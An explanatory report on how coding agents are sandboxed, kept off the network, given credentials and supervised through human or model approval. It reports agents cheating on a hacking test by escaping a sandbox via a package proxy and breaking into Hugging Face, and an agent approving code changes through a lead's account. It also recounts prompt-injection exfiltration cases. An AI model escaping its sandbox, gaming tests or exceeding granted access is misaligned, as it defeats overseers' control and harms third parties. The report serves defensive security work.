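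Codex's sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as commands, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Separate controls apply to MCP servers, connections to other apps and browser use, so a connected tool can still change data on a remote server when the user has chosen the `:read-only` profile.

To cover everything in Claude Code, the user has to put the whole program behind a boundary. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta tool, applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire process, so file tools, MCP servers and hooks are restricted too. A container or virtual machine also encloses the whole program, and Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks all but approved destinations. Anthropic recommends one of these boundaries for any session in bypass mode, and does not consider the command sandbox alone sufficient for fully unattended work.

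If the sandbox wraps the whole program, it has to let Claude Code write to its own settings folder. A session might then change a file there to add a hook that runs outside the sandbox next time. Anthropic advises users to block those files individually. On Linux, the runtime also chooses at launch which project files to protect, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later. It's therefore worth reviewing the writable folders after an unattended session.

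The harder problem is that code written in a sandbox usually ends up outside it. OpenAI gives the example of a code formatter installed in the workspace, which many editors run each time the user saves a file. The sandbox lets the agent change the formatter, and the editor would then run the changed version outside the sandbox. The user might not notice, because git usually doesn't list changes to installed packages. This is one reason OpenAI relies on the model's training as well as the sandbox.

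The dependency update leads to the same situation through ordinary work. The agent edits the tests and uploads them, and a colleague downloads the branch and runs them on a laptop with no sandbox. Many projects also have a server that automatically tests each pull request and may hold its own passwords. It helps to review the changes before running them and to run the tests in a sandbox on those machines too.

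All of this applies even when the sandbox works as designed. In 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported flaws in the sandboxes of several coding agents (Vaughan, 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*).

### Who can loosen the limits

Sandbox settings can come from the user, from the project or from an organisation's administrators. Project settings need the most caution, because they arrive with the repository and a stranger may have written them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let a project's files run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees.

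In Claude Code, a project's settings can't turn off the sandbox's file limits or enable masking, a feature that lets the sandbox use the user's real passwords on approved connections. They can exempt specific commands from the sandbox, but those commands still go through the ordinary permission checks. Claude Code ignores these exemptions if an administrator makes the sandbox compulsory in the way Anthropic recommends.

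Administrators have less control over the developers themselves. Many settings are lists, such as the folders that commands may write to, and Claude Code combines the administrator's list with the developer's. Administrators can lock the lists of readable folders and approved domains, but not the lists of writable folders and commands exempt from the sandbox, so developers can still add to those. This is acceptable if the company only wants to protect developers from their agents, but not if it also needs protection from careless developers.

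Codex administrators can list the profiles that users may choose, and Codex rejects any others, including ones that later versions add. OpenAI's own policy allows only the read-only and workspace-write modes, so employees can't switch to full access. OpenAI also shows a setting that automatically makes the entire `~/development` folder writable. This means fewer approval prompts for people who work on several projects, but an agent updating a dependency in one project could then damage every other project in the folder.

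A policy must also specify what happens when the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing. By default, Claude Code runs the commands without a sandbox. It does the same on Windows outside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. Administrators can make it exit instead. Codex on macOS won't run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy.

GitLab, a code-hosting company, uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime for its own agents. GitLab says that if a job lacks the system permissions the sandbox needs, the job runs without protection and logs a warning. Since version 19.6, owners can require such jobs to fail. Failing would be a better default, since few people read the log of a job that succeeded.

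### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sets out what the chip maker's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers the minimum for coding agents. It has three mandatory controls, aimed mainly at prompt injection:

- Block network access except to known-good destinations, so that an attacker can't take data out or control the computer remotely.
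- Block writes outside the workspace, because the user's home folder contains files that other programs run automatically.
- Block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace, because hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox.

The last control, on configuration files, is the strictest. NVIDIA would let the user approve most other writes outside the workspace case by case, but not an agent's changes to configuration files, which the user should edit by hand. These include files such as CLAUDE.md, which give an agent standing instructions for a project, so an instruction planted there would affect every later session.

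Codex's defaults come close to these requirements, and so does Claude Code's sandbox when it is turned on. Neither fully meets NVIDIA's rule on configuration files. Codex users can override the protection of `.codex`, and Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't include a project's CLAUDE.md. Claude Code's editing tool also works outside the sandbox, where protection depends on permission rules and approvals. Following NVIDIA's rule exactly would stop the agent from keeping its project instructions up to date, which some users want it to do.

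NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, sandboxing the whole editor, using a virtual machine and requiring new approval each time an agent needs an exception. Codex and Claude Code leave most of this to the user. For companies, NVIDIA suggests a list of forbidden files that no user can unlock, free access within the workspace, a few specific exceptions, and a refusal or a prompt for everything else. NVIDIA bases these recommendations on its team's experience with attacks and gives no measurements of how much each one helps.

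### Fewer prompts and fewer accidents

For most users, the immediate benefit of a sandbox is fewer interruptions. Commands that stay within its limits can run without approval, and Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. It hasn't published the number of users, the kinds of tasks or how it made the comparison. The figure also doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. If the sandbox mostly removed prompts for harmless commands, users gained time and may pay closer attention to the remaining prompts, but those commands would have been harmless without it.

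There is less evidence on how much harm sandboxes prevent. In Li's test of Codex's read-only mode, no lasting file changes got through, which suggests that the limits hold in the cases Li tried. Reports from users also suggest that sandboxes help. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), said this happened most often when users had turned on full access and had neither the sandbox nor a model reviewer. He explained that the model tried to use a temporary folder as its home folder, made a mistake and deleted the user's real home folder instead.

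A few reports can't show how much safer the default mode is, especially when we don't know how many people use full access. But in the default mode, the operating system would have refused to delete most of the home folder, which is normally outside the workspace. The same mistaken command could still have deleted the user's uncommitted work, because the project is usually inside the home folder and the agent has permission to change it.

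## How can an agent have network access and credentials without leaking data?

Codex and Claude Code let sandboxed commands read most of the disk, so protecting private files depends largely on the network limits. A leaked customer list can't be recovered the way a deleted folder can be restored from a backup. Cutting off all network access would prevent most leaks, but then the agent couldn't install a package, look up release notes or open a pull request. Someone therefore has to decide which connections the agent may make and which passwords and keys it may use on them.

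### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three abilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out.

If an agent can read private data, read text from untrusted sources, and send data out, an attacker can use a prompt injection to make it leak the private data. Willison's example is an MCP server for GitHub that could read public issues (which anyone can write), read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed what it had read.

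The dependency update also combines them. The release notes and the new package come from strangers, the source code and saved keys are private, and the agent needs the network.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers a planted instruction that makes the agent delete a database without stealing any data. An agent can change which properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could research a problem on the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it gets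 access to internal systems.

Any of the three can be removed, but some removals limit the agent more than others. Meta suggests that a coding agent with access to a company's production systems should avoid untrusted input by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it. That could work for a company's own code, but in the dependency update it would rule out the release notes and arguably the library itself. Keys can be withheld from the agent, but it can't fix code that it isn't allowed to read. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of later blog entries, argues that the agent's ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

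OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Lockdown Mode doesn't keep planted instructions out of the prompt. Willison likes that the limits are fixed rules, because an attacker might fool a model that decided which requests to allow. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

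Whether all this is necessary depends on how reliable models become. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 planted-instruction attacks in an outside evaluation had succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any model acting as a reviewer could catch a malicious package that steals data during an ordinary-looking test setup. He had earlier objected to filters that catch 95% of attacks because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through, and that objection still applies. Meta presents its rule as a temporary measure until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

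Both frameworks address attackers, but an agent that reads only trusted files can still upload the wrong one. Meta notes that following its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

### How egress control works

Egress control limits which outside destinations a program can send data to. Suppose the agent runs `npm install` to get a new release of a package. The sandbox blocks direct connections, so npm has to send its request through a proxy, a program that passes traffic on to the internet. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed and forbidden destinations. It forwards the request if the package registry is listed as allowed and returns an error if it is listed as forbidden. If the registry isn't listed, the harness can ask the user whether to allow the connection.

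Local Codex has separate settings for network access and the proxy, both off by default. A user who turns on only network access gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. Turning on only the proxy has no effect, because there is no traffic to check. With both on, commands can't reach any outside destination until the user allows one. OpenAI advises against allowing every public site except those on a blocklist, since that amounts to broad network access.

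The proxy also blocks connections to the user's own machine and to private networks, unless the user makes an exception. Otherwise an agent could connect to a company database that can't be reached from the internet but is open to every laptop in the office. The block applies even if a permitted hostname resolves to a private address.

Checking domain names has a weakness, because whoever controls a domain can change the address it points to. Codex looks up the address before allowing a connection, but the domain could point somewhere else a moment later. OpenAI says this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends that anyone who expects such an attack also restrict connections at a lower level of the network.

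OpenAI lets its own employees' agents reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Its published example automatically allows only Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's own domains, and forbids a popular site for sharing text anonymously. A short list like this leads to more approval requests, which users can judge well only if they know the domain.

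### Setup with the network, work without it

Codex cloud runs tasks in containers on OpenAI's servers, in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install the project's dependencies, and it has access to any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent is offline by default. If the agent then follows an instruction planted in a README, the configured secrets have already been removed and its commands have no network connection for sending data out.

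This works well when setup can install everything in advance. In the dependency update, the agent raises the version number during the offline phase, when it can no longer download the new release. The user can have the setup phase install that release, or allow the agent to contact the registry. Setup also carries some risk, because a malicious package could run code while both the network and the secrets are available.

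When Codex needs to look something up, by default it searches a cache of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of contacting the live site. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted instructions, though users should still treat the results as untrusted. Using a cache also avoids requests to live pages, which can themselves carry private data to a site's owner. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had got personal details out of the Claude chat service through its page-fetching tool, despite rules on which addresses it could visit. Anthropic has since tightened those rules.

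Codex switches to live search when the user gives it full access, so both protections disappear at the same time. OpenAI's policy for its own staff permits only cached search.

### An allowed domain comes with everything on it

A list of allowed domains is a rather coarse control. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the proxy in front of its virtual machine allowed them. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could get Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those same servers. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic notes that the data got out even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

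Anthropic now describes an allowed domain as a "capability grant", because the agent gets every function that anyone can reach at that domain. In this case, one of those functions stored files for any customer with an account. Anthropic had previously thought of the list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its servers. It forwards only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that session, so Cowork can no longer use someone else's account. The proxy has to look inside the encrypted request, whereas a destination check needs only the hostname. It also has to sit in the virtual machine, because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer.

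In November 2025, PromptArmor found a similar problem in Google's coding tool Antigravity. The default list of allowed sites for its browser included one where anyone can collect incoming data. Lists can also become unsafe over time. Salesforce's agent product still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, and security researchers bought the domain.

The dependency update needs access to at least one broad domain, the code host. A rule that allows GitHub allows every repository on it, including an attacker's. Even a pull request to the right repository can leak data if the repository is public, since anyone can read it. The proxy can't distinguish a bug fix from a password in an upload, so it helps to limit what the agent's account can do and to review the changes before the upload.

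The list also doesn't cover hosted connectors. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, explains that OpenAI's service connects to remote MCP servers, while local ones connect from the developer's environment. A firewall around the sandbox therefore has no effect on data that goes through a remote connector.

### When the dangerous request comes from the user

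In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. An employee had received the prompt by email with a casual request to run it. Most of the prompt was routine setup instructions, but one step was to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside server.

This is only one prompt, so we can't infer from the result how often such tricks work in general. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same with those instructions. It argues that because the request came from the user, only limits in the environment are effective: an egress control that blocks the connection and a file limit that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach.

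Refusing connections to destinations that no task needs is safer than asking for approval, because an employee who has just agreed to run the whole prompt may well approve the connection too.

The exercise also shows a gap in the Rule of Two. The user had copied the agent's instructions from somebody else, but a designer who had removed untrusted content would have considered the agent safe because the instructions came from its own user.

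When the team later shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a service that OpenAI's agents were allowed to contact. In their hacking test, called ExploitGym, the agents had no direct internet access. They could reach Artifactory to install software. OpenAI hosted this package service, which fetched packages from the public registries and kept copies.

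OpenAI (2026) described this environment as "highly isolated" in its first statement, on 21 July. But Artifactory needed its own internet connection to fetch packages, and the agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might have the solutions to their test. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems using further flaws and login tokens that its users had accidentally made public.

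Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

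*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. OpenAI's findings support this explanation. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

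OpenAI had earlier chances to close this route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. The security team found that the agents had compromised Artifactory, blocked the flaw they had used and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again through a different flaw. The repair had fixed one flaw, but the agents could still contact a service with its own internet connection.

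OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access isn't enough if an agent can reach shared services that connect to the internet. It has removed Artifactory from that research environment and now prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific needs. Separate network limits apply at the sandbox and in the wider computing cluster, so a single flaw should no longer give these workloads internet access. OpenAI is also preventing workloads from changing their own network limits. The company accepted slower research while it made the repairs.

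This was far from an ordinary coding session, because the main model was an unreleased research prototype and OpenAI had left out its products' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later found that its production harness and instructions for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. Still, many companies give their coding agents a package service much like this one, because the alternative is to let the agents contact the public registries directly. A safer version would hold only packages that someone had already downloaded and would have no internet connection. The dependency update would then have to wait until somebody added the new release.

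### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

Credentials mattered as much as the network in this incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials. It recommends long-established remedies, namely least privilege, short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of the accounts that machines use.

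Programs usually read passwords from a file or a setting, and any code the agent writes can read them there too. Storing a password in a secrets manager, a protected service for sensitive data, doesn't prevent this if the manager copies the password into the sandbox when the work begins.

OpenAI recommends a credential broker instead, which is a proxy outside the sandbox. In the dependency update, the agent would send its request to the code host without a token. The broker checks that the destination is approved, adds the token and forwards the request. The code host receives a normal authenticated request, and the agent gets the response without having the token.

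| Arrangement | What the agent's code can do with the secret |
|---|---|
| A file or setting in the sandbox | Read it, copy it and use it wherever it is valid |
| Codex cloud's setup phase | Nothing, once the agent's own work has begun |
| A broker outside the sandbox | Use it on approved requests, but not read it |
| Claude Cowork | Use a limited token for the session, while the user's own credentials stay in the host's password store |

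A sandbox usually has to contain some secret, if only to identify itself to the service that controls it. On OpenAI's agent platform, this secret is a key that the agent's code can read. OpenAI therefore makes the key valid only for connecting environments and tells developers to keep their main key outside the sandbox.

A broker prevents token theft but not misuse. If the token behind it can delete branches, an overeager agent can delete them through the broker without ever seeing the token. The token's permissions therefore have to be narrow, for example allowing uploads to one repository but not changes to its main branch. The token should also expire soon, so that a stolen copy is of little use. The tokens that the agents found on the public internet still worked, which is how the agents got into Hugging Face users' accounts.

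OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how a company can issue such tokens. When a user gives the agent a task, the company's login system creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task permits. The harness exchanges it for a short-lived credential for one service and one kind of action. The company can refuse the exchange before the agent contacts the service. The service then makes its own check, because an agent with a valid credential could still attempt an action that isn't part of the task.

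Many developers don't have such a system and run the agent on a laptop full of saved logins. Willison advises them to make sure any credentials the agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. A thief could still use these credentials, but couldn't reach the production database or run up a large bill.

### An identity for the agent

When an agent uses its user's login, other systems can't easily tell the two apart. If the agent deletes a branch, the code host records that the programmer deleted it, and an administrator who wants to stop the agent may have to lock the programmer out as well. Sharing a login among many workloads makes this worse. Many workloads in OpenAI's research environment used the same Artifactory login, and OpenAI removed it from new workloads during the repairs in early July.

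OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from employees' identities but linked to the person it is working for. The identity should cover the agent's software, the running copy of it and the current task. The code host could then record which agent deleted a branch, during which task and for which programmer. It could also give the agent fewer rights than the programmer has. This does little good if the programmer's own token is in a file the agent can read, since the agent can use it to act as the programmer.

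Giving an agent its own identity lets responders revoke its access without revoking the user's. Anthropic can do this with Claude Cowork's session token. OpenAI warns that revoking a credential and stopping an agent are separate operations. An agent that has lost its credential may continue work already under way, and a token it passed to another service may remain valid after the agent has stopped. Responders need to revoke the credential and stop the agent, then check that both worked.

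Anthropic still considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user and inherit the user's permissions. It expects a blend of the two. If an agent has its own identity, someone must set up and maintain its permissions. Inheriting the user's access is simpler, but it usually gives the agent far more access than the task requires.

Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST, the US standards institute, to apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft includes questions about how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*).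 It drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST now provides a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and is inviting more, but the project's scope is still under discussion.

National cyber agencies have moved faster on general advice. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced a joint guide to adopting agentic AI carefully with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A proposed internet standard covers how agents should log in and prove what they may do, but OpenAI notes that it is an individual draft without the standards body's formal backing. For now, a company that wants separate, revocable identities for its coding agents has to build them from the login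 systems it already uses for employees and servers.

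## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Sandboxes and network limits don't settle whether to allow some actions. A command may need to change a file outside the workspace or contact an unfamiliar server, and `git push` changes a repository that other people use. The harness pauses the agent and shows the user an approval prompt, unless a model reviewer makes the decision.

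There are good reasons to ask the user. Only the user knows whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include branches on the shared code host. They can refuse a deletion before it happens, and they have a reason to be careful because the lost work would be their own or a colleague's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the practice partly to aviation, where a person guards against unintended harm, and to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions. The EU's AI Act also treats human oversight as a main safeguard.

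Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but relied on users to approve file changes, shell commands and network access. Anthropic considered this workable because most Claude Code users were developers. Anthropic still says that for someone who carefully checks every action, having a model review them instead is "arguably a regression".

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic says approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them, appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Users approved about 93% of permission prompts in an earlier count and 97% in figures Anthropic published in August 2026. By then, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

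A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99, and many requests during a dependency update will be to rerun the tests. The 62% also combines two different choices, since permanently allowing one test command gives the agent much less freedom than turning off the prompts. Some sessions in bypass mode may have run inside a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends.

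Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read some of what Claude Code shows them. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people notice danger. Users also have less reason to object to a command that carries out a plan they have already accepted.

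### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous requests people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

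Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue could explain the decline, although each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but based on these figures, most fresh reviewers would still approve a dangerous command.

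The testers also lacked much of what should make a user a good reviewer. They hadn't chosen the project, didn't own the files, and would have lost nothing if the files were deleted. People at work may do better. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated. The command in the study was also clearly dangerous, whereas the overeager actions in Anthropic's incident log looked like reasonable steps. The rate for real users could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

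Anthropic published this result in the announcement that made its model reviewer the default, so it has an interest in the finding. The announcement doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. That refusal rate matters because someone who refused one prompt in ten at random would "catch" 10% of the dangerous ones. The text calls the participants professional testers, but the chart caption, which Willison reproduces, calls them developers. Willison still accepts the main point, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

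People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, and they blocked 59.6% of the 7 that went beyond the task. There were few prompts, they described each action in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so the participants had good reason to stay alert. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

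### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many people who say they carefully review a coding agent's code still often approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

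The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because the survey asked about seven types of action and one was enough to count. Approving a familiar command without a close look can also be sensible, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It is more worrying that 21% often approved reading secrets or other sensitive files without a close look, and that 36% did so for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools. The answers are self-reported, and the respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample of developers.

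Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that actions are harder to review than code because the user has to predict what an action will do. A reviewer can read a code change and come back to it later.

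Developers may also overestimate how careful they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

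Reading carefully may not be enough, either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found the fault when a check visibly failed, but often missed it and remained confident when the faulty code passed the checks. This was a study of code review, but a dangerous command presents a similar problem when the approval prompt looks like any other.

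### What the prompt shows

Many approval prompts give the user little information for judging the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks as routine as one to run `npm test`, and neither shows much about the code that will run.

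*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts lead to better decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

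Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
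| The same facts, with a plain statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The plain statement may have helped too, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts, which is acceptable a few times a day but not a few hundred times. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, so the percentages may not apply to coding.

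The harness also has to be able to determine what an action will do before the prompt can describe it plainly. It can show the exact lines that a file edit will change, but it can't determine in advance what running a test suite will do. A sandbox can help by stopping the program at a particular step, such as when the tests try to contact a server, so that the prompt can name that server.

### Fewer and larger decisions

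Longer prompts are practical only if there are fewer of them. A sandbox already makes many prompts unnecessary, and a harness can filter the rest. Before Claude Code had a model reviewer, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that sent each action to a small model. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the prototype automatically approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. The person then sees a dangerous action only if the small model classifies it as sensitive.

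Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one large one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. In the dependency update, the plan might be to install the new release, repair the tests and open a pull request from a new branch. A user can see at once if the agent has chosen the wrong library or intends to rewrite half the project. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents had intervened because of this kind of problem, where the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

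Users can't catch many dangerous actions by approving a high-level plan because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, the plan doesn't let them catch a mistake in the details of a single command. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, the plan would have said "run the tests", and a careful user would have approved it. Plan approval therefore works best when a sandbox limits the individual steps and the agent still has to ask before actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally, even with its model reviewer turned on.

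### Approving once or for good

A "Don't ask again" option reduces interruptions, but it applies the user's decision to situations they haven't seen. NVIDIA advises approving each exception to the sandbox separately, which avoids this problem and needn't cause approval fatigue if exceptions are rare.

Salerno and colleagues similarly advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A middle course is to narrow lasting permissions. In the system tested in *Options, Not Clicks*, "Always Allow" covered only a specific boundary instead of everything the tool could do. For the dependency update, the user could allow uploads only to the new branch.

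People who set rules in advance may still have to decide on individual actions. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the task, participants approved two thirds of the requests. This group blocked about 40% of all actions beyond the task, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided every action individually.

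An approval also has to come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than a change's author to approve it before it was merged into the main code. Of 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. If agents had their own identities, the code host could refuse their approvals.

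### Watching instead of approving

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code use up to early 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

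This may be a better use of attention, since someone following the work can notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which is rarely clear from a single command. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic also warns that users will find it harder to notice an agent going off track as its commands become more ambitious and as they run several agents at once.

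An interruption also comes too late for an action that is quick and irreversible. The agent that followed links out of its test folder deleted the live files in under two minutes, so its user would have had to watch closely to save even some of them.

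## Can a second model approve actions in a person's place?

A model reviewer can check each action before it runs, and its performance doesn't have to decline over a long session as a person's does. Anthropic added this kind of review to Claude Code in March 2026 as an opt-in feature called auto mode, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and later on every plan. OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April. Both reviewers are language models, so they make mistakes, and attackers can try to mislead them.

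### How auto mode decides

As Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains, Claude Code takes each tool call through the same steps:

1. It applies the user's permission rules, except for the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends.
2. If no rule matches, it allows calls that only read, as well as edits to files in the workspace. The exceptions are changes to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, and the first read outside the workspace, which the user decides on.
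3. It sends nearly everything else to the model reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

Workspace edits skip the review because they are routine and a check would slow each one down. Anthropic also reasons that users can inspect these edits later with git.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to lean towards blocking and gives a one-word answer on whether to block the call. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the model gets the same text again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. This second stage adds fairly little computation because it can reuse most of the first stage's. The reviewer was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default, even if another model does the coding.

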